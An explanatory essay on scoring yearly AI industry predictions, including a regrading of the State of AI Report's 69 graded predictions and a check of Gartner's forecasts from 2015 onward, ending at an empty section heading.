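# How yearly industry predictions about AI have held up

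## What counts as a yearly prediction and how to score one

A year-ahead prediction is a published claim about artificial intelligence (AI) that its author expects to come true by a stated date, usually within one to three years. Most appear in lists published late in the year. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm for corporate technology departments, released its predictions for "2026 and beyond" at its own conference in Orlando in October, and newspapers, investors and company executives add theirs until about the new year. Hardly anyone checks the predictions later. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in grading its own list every year.

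Yearly predictions are worth grading because they can be checked when the year ends. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, have no track record because it has not happened yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that most past forecasts of this kind were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking.

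### Who publishes them, and why

Consultancies produce the most predictions. In *The business of expectations*, a study of Gartner and its trade, Pollock and Williams (2010) call such firms "promissory organisations", go-betweens that routinely produce and sell claims about the future. In the 1980s a few large management consultancies began to sell information about new computer systems, and by 2010 hundreds of firms did so. Their customers must choose complicated products that they cannot easily judge.

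Accuracy is only part of what these customers pay for. Gartner's Hill, Aykens and colleagues, presenting the 2019 list, told clients to use the predictions as "planning assumptions", and the firm gave a free copy to anyone who completed a form, which presumably also brought in some new customers. In the Gartner webinar *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, Duncan (2022) said the point of a prediction is "not to be right" but to provoke thinking. Predictions can also support a business case, a use that is over within weeks, long before anyone can know whether they were true. Duncan polled the audience on how they used the predictions, and one of the answers offered was as "quotable quotes" that make a business case more credible. A technology buyer named Morley told the trade site Tech Monitor that a prediction paper occasionally lends weight to a case for a project.

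Journalists need material for year-end lists, and a consultancy's forecasts are ready to print. Kobie's (2026) article *Gartner*, for the trade site IT Pro, reported the firm's view of the next three years and attributed it to Gartner. Investors use predictions to advertise their judgement to founders and to people with money to invest, and they may own shares in the companies a prediction favours.

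Executives have products to sell, and Pollock and Williams describe how technology suppliers announce visions of the future to win commitments from customers and hold off competitors, sometimes by sowing doubt about a rival technology. They also cite earlier work on how innovators deliberately set their first promises high to attract sponsors. So one should expect such predictions to err mostly by promising too much too soon.

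An executive can also help a prediction come true. The standard example is Moore's law, the 1960s forecast that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Manufacturers believed it and funded the research that helped make it true. If the head of an AI company correctly predicts what the company will release next year, that is weaker evidence of foresight than the same prediction from an outsider.

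Nearly all of this is grey literature, meaning material that appears outside peer-reviewed journals and academic presses, such as consultancy reports, press releases, blogs and interviews. Librarians often define the term more narrowly. The "Luxembourg definition" of 1997 covers what governments, universities and businesses produce and commercial publishers do not control. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing must not be the producer's primary activity. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) kept that condition and proposed four new attributes, including legal protection as intellectual property and enough quality for a library to want to keep the document. These definitions exclude a newspaper's list of predictions, because publishing is a newspaper's main business. HealthKnowledge, a British teaching resource on public health, also gives a broader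 definition that includes almost everything except peer-reviewed books and journals. The broader definition suits AI predictions better, because newspaper forecasts are not peer-reviewed either.

The label "grey literature" describes how a source was published, not how good it is. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017), written for software engineers, sorts grey sources by how much control the outlet has over what appears in it. White papers and magazines are in the top tier, marked "high credibility", news articles and annual reports are in the middle, and blogs and tweets are at the bottom. This ranking is a sensible guide to claims about the present, but it helps much less with claims about next year, because no writer can look up next year's facts, however well edited the outlet is.

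### Four kinds of claim

A single list could include four quite different predictions about a hypothetical AI product that writes the letters hospitals send to family doctors when a patient goes home.

- A capability claim is about what an AI system will be able to do: "By the end of 2027 an AI system will write discharge letters that senior doctors rate as accurate as those of their junior colleagues."
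- An adoption claim is about how many people or organisations will use, buy or abandon AI: "By the end of 2027, 40% of German hospitals will use AI to write discharge letters."
- An effect claim is about what AI will change, such as jobs, productivity or output: "By the end of 2027 AI will cut the time German hospital doctors spend on paperwork by a third."
- An event claim is that a particular deal, law, product or lawsuit will happen: "Before the end of 2027 a patient will sue a German hospital over a letter that an AI system wrote."

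One of these can happen without the others. The system might do very well in a trial while hospitals wait for legal approval, or hospitals might buy it and doctors then spend the time they saved checking the letters.

The four claims also need different evidence. A capability claim needs a test and somebody to run it. An adoption claim needs a survey, and the answer depends heavily on whether "use" means one pilot ward or every ward. The lawsuit claim is easy to check because a lawsuit leaves a court record. The effect claim is the hardest to settle. Even if paperwork falls by a third, the grader still has to show that AI was the reason by comparing the result with what would have happened without it.

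Any of the four predictions above can be right in substance but late, so timing is not a fifth kind of claim. For example, 40% of hospitals might use the system, but not until 2029. Telling late predictions from wrong ones matters to anyone who wants to use a list rather than just score it. If a publisher's failed predictions tend to come true two years late, a reader can correct for that by moving the dates, but this won't help if the predictions never come true.

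### Verdicts and hit rates

Resolving a prediction means deciding, using a stated source and date, whether it came true. Suppose the invented adoption claim names a yearly survey by a hospital association as its source. There are then five possible outcomes.

| What the survey shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 43% of hospitals at the end of 2027 | Hit: the claim came true as worded by the deadline |
| 35% at the end of 2027 | Partial: right in direction, but a stated condition failed |
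| 12% at the end of 2027, and never 40% | Miss |
| 12% at the end of 2027, then 41% in 2029 | Late hit: a miss whose event happened after the deadline |
| Nothing, because the association dropped the question | Cannot be resolved |

The State of AI Report uses the same idea of a partial and gives three ways to earn one: the right event at the wrong size, the right trend through the wrong company, or a threshold that the world approached but did not cross. The wording of a prediction doesn't settle whether 25% is a partial or a miss, so the grader has to decide. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, advises readers to be suspicious of partials.

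Two rates summarise a list. With H hits, P partials and M misses (late hits included among the misses):

$$\text{strict hit rate} = \frac{H}{H+P+M} \qquad\qquad \text{half-credit rate} = \frac{H + \tfrac{1}{2}P}{H+P+M}$$

Say a list has twelve predictions, of which four are hits, three are partials, three are misses and two cannot be resolved. Only the ten graded predictions count, so the strict rate is 4/10, or 40%, and the half-credit rate is 5.5/10, or 55%. If one of the three misses comes true a year later, it becomes a late hit and neither rate changes.

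This calculation excludes the two unresolvable predictions. Counting them as failures lowers the strict rate to 4/12, or 33%. Excluding them lets a publisher raise its hit rate by writing predictions that nobody can grade, so it makes sense to print the number of unresolvable predictions next to the rate.

Generous grading affects the two rates differently. On this list of ten, regrading one miss as a partial raises the half-credit rate by five points and leaves the strict rate unchanged. Regrading a partial as a hit raises the strict rate by ten points and the half-credit rate by five. A single good or bad year is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because ten predictions is a small sample. A forecaster with an even chance on each of ten unrelated claims will score 30% or less about one year in six, and 70% or more just as often.

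### The Brier score

A hit rate takes no account of how sure the forecaster was. The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for forecasts such as "80% chance of rain". In its common modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

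$$(f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that does not happen scores $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$. If it does happen, the score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all forecasts, from 0 for perfection to 1 for being certain and wrong every time. Brier's original version added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and the same failed 80% forecast scores 1.28. Published Brier scores may use either version, so it helps to check which one before comparing them.

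Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they believed because it would score better. His formula removes the temptation. If the true chance of the event is $p$, the forecaster's expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $f = p$. A person who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if they say 100%. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting what AI will do to jobs, recommends scores of this type because they penalise forecasters who are confident and wrong.

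The Brier score cannot be used for most yearly AI lists because almost no list states a probability. This is easy to overlook because the lists are full of percentages. For example, Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 physical AI systems, such as robots, will assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies. The 80% is a share of workers, and Gartner does not say how likely it thinks that outcome is.

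Gartner's analysts once published probabilities with their forecasts. *Gartner Study on DBMS Identifies Spending and Deployment Trends* (Graham and Feinberg, 2006) gave a 0.7 probability that MySQL, an open-source database program, would be "a serious choice" for mission-critical applications by 2008. Even with a probability, nobody can score the outcome as 1 or 0 without first deciding what counts as a serious choice.

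Scoring every bare prediction as a claim of 100% certainty would add nothing to the strict hit rate. Each hit would score 0 and everything else 1, so the average would be the share of predictions that failed. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian centre for weather and climate research, lists different methods for different sorts of forecast. Its methods for forecasts in words include sorting the results into categories, as hit, partial and miss do.

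### Wording, selection and base rates

Vague wording is one of three things that can distort a hit rate even when the arithmetic is right. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, says that high-status pundits learn to sound daring without specifying conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Readers interpret vague phrases very differently. In the slides for *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016), interpretations of "it might happen" range from 9% to 64%, and those of "a real possibility" from 22% to 89%.

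Vague quantities also make predictions hard to score. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said that the iPhone would not win "any significant market share". Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, which summarises a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, points out that the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world market for all mobile phones. Ballmer's prediction looks wrong by the first figure but defensible by the second, and his wording leaves unclear which to use.

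Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst review old predictions at an industry conference, in front of more than 200 people. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be "a mainstream activity" on 80% of campuses by 2001. About five years after that deadline, the analyst asked whether it had come true, and very few people raised a hand. The analyst then asked who had many hybrid or blended courses, got a few more hands, and concluded that part of the prediction was coming true. The 80% was precise enough, but "mainstream" was vague enough to let the analyst count hybrid courses. Pollock and Williams came away thinking that failed provocations of this sort do a firm little harm.

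The same analyst also chose which old slides to show, and choosing which predictions to grade distorts the score too. If a publisher makes 40 predictions and 16 come true, its hit rate is 40%. A review of ten of them that included eight hits would report 80% without making a false statement. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since people remember the predictions that worked. Public reviews are also often partial for commercial reasons. *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, from Forrester, another research firm, describes the biggest hit and the biggest miss and leaves the rest to a separate report. The only real protection is to grade every prediction on the original list.

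A hit rate should be compared with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen anyway. Suppose that buyers acquire one in ten well-known AI start-ups in a typical year. A forecaster who predicts "no acquisition" for twenty of them will be right about eighteen times, a hit rate of 90%, without giving readers any new information. Another forecaster who names five that will be bought and gets two right has a hit rate of only 40%, but that is four times what chance would give. The State of AI Report notes, about its own record, that forecasting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. The Forrester review says that a firm whose predictions all come true probably played safe by recapping existing trends.

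Brier's paper compares forecasts with those of somebody who knows only the base rate, which is the fair comparison. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42 on his two-outcome scale, and the actual forecasts did better, at 0.19. The gap between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill.

Whoever scores a list of AI predictions has to choose a baseline for each kind of claim. For acquisitions or new laws, the baseline is usually that the event does not happen. For AI capabilities, it is that test scores keep rising, as they have year after year, so predicting that they will stall is the riskier claim. A correct prediction that AI will get better at writing software next year should therefore earn very little credit, while a correct prediction of how much better, by which date and on which test could earn a good deal.

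## The State of AI Report, 2018 to 2026: 69 graded predictions

The State of AI Report contains the longest public record of yearly AI predictions. Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it as a free slide deck every year since June 2018, until 2022 with another investor, Ian Hogarth. In 2023 TIME called it a "popular bellwether for the AI industry". Each deck ends with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following deck grades them. By October 2026 the team had made 78 predictions and graded 69.

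The forecasters also have money in the market they forecast. The State of AI Report (2023) discloses that its authors invest in or advise companies whose work it covers, and many of their predictions concern funding rounds, stock-market listings and takeovers. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) mentions holdings in the self-driving company Wayve and the robotics company Sereact.

### How the team writes and grades predictions

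According to the State of AI Report website, every prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, so that readers can check it within about a year. The next report gives a one-line reason for each verdict. Benaich's team promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication or change a verdict without saying so. *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) adds that a separate grade for partly correct predictions avoids "rounding a nearby event into a complete success".

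State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page has a full, downloadable scorecard that lists each prediction with its verdict and the reason for it. The record is unusually useful because outsiders can redo the grading.

Some predictions don't follow the rules. The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that deep learning would continue "to dominate the discussion", and a year later the team graded this a partial, with the reason "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Six predictions from 2018 to 2021 were that some company or lab would make a breakthrough. The team counted four as hits, one as a partial and one as a miss, which is better than its average. I suspect the vagueness of "breakthrough" helped.

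The twelve-month prediction period has also varied in length. Benaich's *State of AI Report* came out on 28 June 2019 and the next edition on 1 October 2020, so the 2019 predictions had fifteen months to come true. They have the best score of any year.

### The published score

The team's own count is 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate is therefore 48% (33/69), or 57% (39.5/69) with half credit for partials. The site's yearly "accuracy" figures use half credit, so the table below adds the strict rate.

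| Deck | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

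The team has tended to quote the lower score in its launch posts. Air Street Press, the firm's newsletter, reported 5/9 for the 2022 predictions and 5/10 for the 2024 predictions, with no credit for partly correct ones.

In July 2026 the team also sorted the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 decks by topic. The last column below adds the 2025 predictions, using the topic labels on the scorecard.

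| Topic | Graded, 2018–2024 | Hits | Partials | Misses | Half-credit | Half-credit with 2025 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 68% of 11 |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 64% of 7 |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 67% of 3 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 63% of 4 |
| Media | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 50% of 5 |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% | 64% of 18 |
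| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% | 44% of 8 |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 43% of 7 |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 38% of 4 |

The rows add up to 57 because the team's table leaves out two topics with one prediction each. The prediction about university degrees in AI was a hit, and the one about the popularity of JAX, a programming tool, was a miss.

The team concludes that it is better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. The table supports the claim about dealmakers. The failed hardware predictions include a wave of takeovers among chip start-ups and a $500 billion valuation for ASML, which makes the machines that print chips and was worth about $165 billion at the deadline. The claim about governments has weaker support, because policy predictions scored 67%, slightly above research, and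 the low figure for geopolitics comes from four predictions.

### Two research hits

On 1 October 2020, the State of AI Report predicted that attention-based neural networks would move from language to computer vision and set records there. Attention lets a network weigh each part of its input against the others. Transformers, which are built around attention, had already taken over language processing, but image recognition still relied on convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. As evidence, the report's page *The Calls We Got Right* cites Google's Vision Transformer, which matched or beat the leading convolutional networks at classifying images. A year after the prediction, vision transformers held first place on ImageNet, the standard image classification test.

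This claim correctly described a lasting change in the field, and the team considers it probably its most consequential. It was not far ahead of events, since Google's paper appeared later the same month.

The other hit was a prediction in *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would overtake it on a range of reasoning tests within a year. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the model works through a problem step by step before it answers. The report cited OpenAI's results on a mathematics competition for American school students, where o1 scored about 84 and OpenAI's previous model about 13.

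The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model about three months later and reported better results than o1's on two mathematics tests and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The team calls this its most difficult success, which I think overstates it a little. The same 2024 deck describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 had become the first open model to close the gap with the best closed ones, so anybody who extended that trend would have expected an open model to catch up with o1 too. Few people expected it to happen so quickly, but the prediction set only a one-year limit.

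### Right, but late

In June 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The verdict a year later was "Did not happen." By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A company that looked for other chip suppliers because of the 2018 prediction would have been several years early, which is much better than being too late.

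The second late hit is harder to confirm. The October 2023 State of AI Report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The 2024 report graded this a miss, with the comment "let's give it another year". The report's website now describes the miss as overtaken by events, but doesn't name the model or the date.

Companies rarely publish what a training run costs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by another group of forecasters, could not establish whether any company had done a much larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A billion-dollar run has very probably happened by now, given that four American cloud companies plan to invest about $733 billion in 2026. But nobody outside the companies can say how late the prediction came true.

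Another missed prediction from 2018 also seems to have come true late, although the team does not mention it. They predicted that the first drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results within a year. Benaich's 2026 deck lists two drugs from AI-first companies with Phase 3 trials that are recruiting patients. Drugs usually reach these large final trials only after encouraging results in smaller ones.

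The team accepts that predictions that come true late should count as misses, writing that "a one-year clock punishes calls that are early, and it should". Counting the chip and training-cost predictions as hits would raise the strict rate from 48% to 51%.

### The humanoid miss

The October 2024 State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find products that customers wanted. Air Street Press explained this doubt by comparing the robots to self-driving cars. Waymo had needed fifteen years and more than $10 billion to get going, and Apple had given up after spending $1 billion.

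Investment roughly doubled instead, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised over $1 billion of that at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier.

In *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, the State of AI Report team attributes its mistake to assuming that investors would wait for evidence of demand. Investors put money in because the language-model boom might spread to robots, and they could keep doing so for years before anybody knew whether the robots were useful. The team maintains that its doubts about the product may still prove right.

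That seems fair, but the mistake is slightly embarrassing for a venture capitalist because it concerned the behaviour of other venture capitalists. It also suggests that forecasting investment in a technology requires separate reasoning from forecasting the technology itself.

### The 2025 list

The ten predictions made on 9 October 2025 did worst on the strict measure. The team graded them in the deck for *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), launched on 8 October 2026.

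| Prediction for October 2025 to October 2026 | Verdict | What happened, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab takes the lead on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 led a ranking for web development in July |
| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US administration | Hit | Poolside and Nvidia released open models, and Reflection promised to |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Several groups reported discoveries, but experts did not agree on their importance |
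| An AI-driven cyberattack prompts the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | Partial | AI risks reached the UN Security Council, but no attack had led to it |
| A film made largely with AI wins major praise and causes a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it |
| Opposition to data centres sweeps the US and sways some 2026 elections | Partial | It became a campaign issue, but the elections were still to come |
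| Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial | Trump signed an order against state laws, but the Court has not ruled against it |
| AI agents account for over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising spending on agents reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence for either figure |
| A game generated live by AI is the most watched on Twitch, a video-streaming site | Miss | The five most watched games were all conventional |
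| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine | Miss | Some discussion, but no such doctrine |

Six of these predictions require two conditions to be met, such as an order and a court ruling. If each condition has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 36%. These six produced one hit, four partials and one miss. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, defends keeping both conditions because that tests the actual claim rather than a looser theme, and I agree. But the low score is then partly a result of combining two conditions in one prediction.

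The data-centre prediction was graded partial, but it was still useful because few people were talking about data centres as an election issue in 2025. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, while 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between April and June.

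It also could not have been graded a hit on time, because the deck comes out in early October and American elections are in November. The team had made the same mistake in 2023, when it predicted that regulators would investigate a generative-AI media company for misuse during the 2024 election campaign. That prediction received a partial in October 2024 because "there's still time", and the scorecard still gives this reason two years later.

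*The Year AI Went Industrial*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also misjudged the list. It said the 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course" and gave as its example the retailer prediction, which failed.

### Checking the hits against their wording

The published reasons are short but often detailed enough to check a verdict. In seven of the 33 hits, the reason does not support the prediction as worded.

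**The AI song.** The 2023 deck predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American chart, or the Spotify list Top Hits 2024. The team counted the prediction as correct because "Heart on My Sleeve" had supposedly done it the year before and another song had reached number 27 in Germany. This is a miss, because "Heart on My Sleeve" came out before the prediction was made and the prediction didn't cover the German chart.

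The 2023 deck also predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running a trained model). When Benaich and Chalmers graded the prediction a year later, its wording had changed to "acquires or builds". No such acquisition had happened, but they counted the prediction as correct because OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising money for chips and Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were improving their own.

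As first worded, this prediction was a miss. The original wording is in the 2023 deck and in a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, where traders put the chance at 31% shortly before the grading. The scorecard notes in brackets that the 2024 deck broadened the wording, but it presents the broader version as the prediction, on a website whose stated policy is never to edit predictions.

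The State of AI Report 2021 predicted that small models combining transformers and convolutions would match the record accuracy on ImageNet with ten times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The record-holder had 2.44 billion parameters and an accuracy of 90.88%. The team graded the prediction a hit because Google's MaxViT, with 475 million parameters, "almost matched" the record at 89.53%. But MaxViT was less accurate and only about five times smaller, so the prediction was a partial by the team's own rules.

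Four more hits look like partials for similar reasons:

- In 2018 the authors predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. Their evidence was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-2 model. OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, such as fake text, rather than rivalry between states.
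- In 2021 they predicted that game-playing systems with transformer-based models of their environment would surpass humans in large, rich games. The reason given is that two systems "make progress in this direction".
- In 2022 they predicted that over $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", meaning groups that work on making AI behave as intended. The evidence is money raised by Anthropic, which does such research but also builds and sells some of the most powerful models. The scorecard cites a deal of up to $4 billion and the page of successful calls cites a different one of $450 million.
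- The 2025 prediction about open models required a major lab to change course in order to please the administration. The published reason shows open releases, mostly from companies that are not usually counted among the major labs, and no such motive.

The regrading moves five hits to partials and two to misses. The count becomes 26 hits, 18 partials and 25 misses, and the new rates are

$$\text{strict} = \frac{26}{69} = 38\% \qquad\qquad \text{half-credit} = \frac{26 + 9}{69} = 51\%$$

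Six more hits are open to question, but I left them as hits because a reasonable grader could defend each one. Microsoft "demonstrated training" of a huge model, which is not clearly the same as producing one. The team counted AlphaFold 2 as a breakthrough "beyond AlphaFold". It accepted GPT-4's reported 13 trillion words or word-pieces of training data as ten times the 1.4 trillion of an earlier model, when it is about nine times. It counted a million "users" of audio tools as evidence for 100,000 "developers", and Shutterstock, a stock-photo library, as a site for user-generated content. It also counted an app made by somebody who could not code as a hit without giving a date for the app's sudden popularity. Three of the six are industry predictions, the topic with the best published score.

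Some verdicts were harsh. The 2018 deep-learning prediction got a partial even though the reason given begins with "Yes". A 2024 prediction that the EU would apply its AI Act more softly than expected also got a partial, even though the European Commission, according to the reason given, was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code.

| Grading | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict | Half-credit |
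|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| Seven doubtful hits regraded | 26 | 18 | 25 | 38% | 51% |
| The same, with the two harsh partials raised to hits | 28 | 16 | 25 | 41% | 52% |
| Seven regraded, and the six defensible hits lowered to partials | 20 | 24 | 25 | 29% | 46% |

The half-credit rate moves much less than the strict one, because most of the disputed predictions were at least near the truth.

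Some of the partials also look generous. In July 2026, State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* set out how to grade the prediction about Trump's executive order. A hit required a Supreme Court ruling, and injunctions from lower courts would support a partial. If the lawsuits didn't reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". In October the team graded the prediction a partial, but its explanation mentions no injunction, so under the July rule it should probably be a miss. Regrading it and the 2023 election prediction as misses would lower the half-credit rate by another 1.5 percentage points.

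The team apparently did not add the Supreme Court condition after publication. I checked because Manifold's *SOAI#10* market quotes a shorter version that only calls the order unconstitutional. *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), dated three days after the deck, already includes the Court.

### How much 69 predictions can show

Even with perfect grading, 69 predictions leave a good deal of room for luck. Suppose each prediction had the same unknown chance of success. A standard formula, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a 95% interval for that chance, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of predictions and $z = 1.96$:

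$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval runs from about 36% to 59% with 33 hits out of 69, and from 27% to 49% with the regraded 26 hits. The real uncertainty is larger because the predictions are not independent. A single investment boom can determine the outcome of several of them.

There are far too few predictions per topic to rank the topics by accuracy. Geopolitics and investment each had one hit in four predictions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 70%. Even industry, with seven hits in ten, has an interval of 40% to 89%, which overlaps with every other topic's.

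The poor result for 2025 may be luck too. At its earlier rate of 53%, the team would score two or fewer out of ten about 4% of the time. That is rare for a single list, but the record has eight lists, and the worst of them will usually seem unusual.

The team argues that its 48% strict rate shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, because most of its predictions are about events with a low base rate, such as a particular takeover collapsing or a threshold being crossed within a year. I think this is right about most of the list, but it doesn't apply to five predictions that things would stay roughly as they were: deep learning would keep dominating, self-driving cars would remain mostly in research, Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, global AI governance would make little progress, and Nvidia's rivals would fail to weaken its position. Four were hits and one was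 a partial. Without these five, the strict rate is 45% as published and 34% after the regrading.

A 34% success rate shows real foresight if the typical prediction had a one-in-five chance of coming true, but none if the typical chance was two in five. The State of AI Report has never attached probabilities to its predictions, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much foresight they show. The nine predictions for 2027 have no probabilities either, and one of them consists entirely of the words "AGI 2027". The website now lets readers vote on the open predictions, and if the team saves those votes, they can be compared with the results at the next grading.

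## Gartner's percentages, 2015 to 2026

Gartner's analysts usually predict percentages, in the form "by year Y, X% of organisations will do Z". Checking these takes much more work than checking the State of AI team's predictions, which are usually about events such as a takeover or a new record. The grader needs a survey that defines the organisations and Z as Gartner did, but Gartner's press releases rarely give those definitions, and the firm's later figures often measure something slightly different.

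### Robot bosses, chatbots and alchemy

In October 2015 Gartner's analysts predicted that by 2018 "more than 3 million workers globally" would have a "robo-boss". They meant software that uses customer ratings and measurements of each worker's output to make decisions that only human managers used to make (Gartner, 2015).

The prediction is a fair description of how the ride-hailing company Uber manages its drivers. The app hands out trips, sets fares and can lock out drivers whose ratings fall too low. Uber reported 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, enough on its own to make the prediction correct. But Uber already had about a million drivers in late 2015 and was growing very quickly, so the prediction mostly extended a trend. A strict grader could also object that the drivers are self-employed and have no boss, as Uber's lawyers usually argue.

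In the same list, Gartner predicted that by 2020 software agents "outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. Its analysts excluded the automated agents of 2015 because people still controlled them. The prediction failed by a wide margin. In October 2026, the State of AI team still found no evidence that AI agents accounted for 5% of any large retailer's online sales.

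Gartner also expected machines to write 20% of business content, such as shareholder reports and legal documents, by 2018. That was almost certainly too early, because programs that write fluent text on nearly any subject only arrived in the following years. Machines may well write 20% of it by now, but nobody measures the share.

In February 2018 Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2020 a quarter of customer service operations would integrate virtual assistants or chatbots "across engagement channels", up from less than 2% in 2017. On the same day, Gartner vice president Gene Alvarez said that more than half of organisations had already invested in such assistants. Both figures can be right only if most organisations that had invested in a chatbot had not yet integrated it across channels.

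The best later evidence is from Gartner (2019), which reported that 52% of telecoms organisations had deployed chatbots. Telecoms companies handle huge numbers of customer calls and probably bought chatbots earlier than most, so this figure is weak support for the prediction. A chatbot on one web page is also not integrated across channels. The prediction had already come true under the loose definition when Gartner published it, and there seems to be no outcome data for the strict one.

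In its list for 2019, Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2020, 80% of AI projects would "remain alchemy, run by wizards whose talents won't scale widely". No survey could measure that directly, and the nearest data covers organisations, not projects. Gartner reported in September 2026 that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach, based on 1,303 respondents surveyed between January and April (Gibson, 2026, *Businesses still battle to scale AI*). So AI skills probably did stay in small pockets of most companies through 2020 and for years afterwards, but the survey can't confirm the 80% figure. Gartner was also predicting that an existing situation would continue, which is usually safer than predicting a change.

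Gartner's boldest early predictions were about the effects of AI. On the same 2018 list, it predicted that face recognition would cut the number of missing people in "mature markets" by 80% between 2018 and 2023. The FBI's national database received about 613,000 missing-person reports in 2018 and about 563,000 in 2023, a fall of 8%, so the prediction was clearly wrong, whatever caused the decline.

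Other predicted effects are impossible to verify because nobody can separate AI's contribution from other causes. Gartner (2017) predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million in 2020, but the pandemic changed employment that year by far more than the predicted net gain of half a million jobs. In 2018, Gartner's analysts predicted 20 million fewer visits to American emergency departments by 2023 because chronically ill patients would enrol in AI-assisted remote care.

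### How "erroneous outcomes" became "85% fail"

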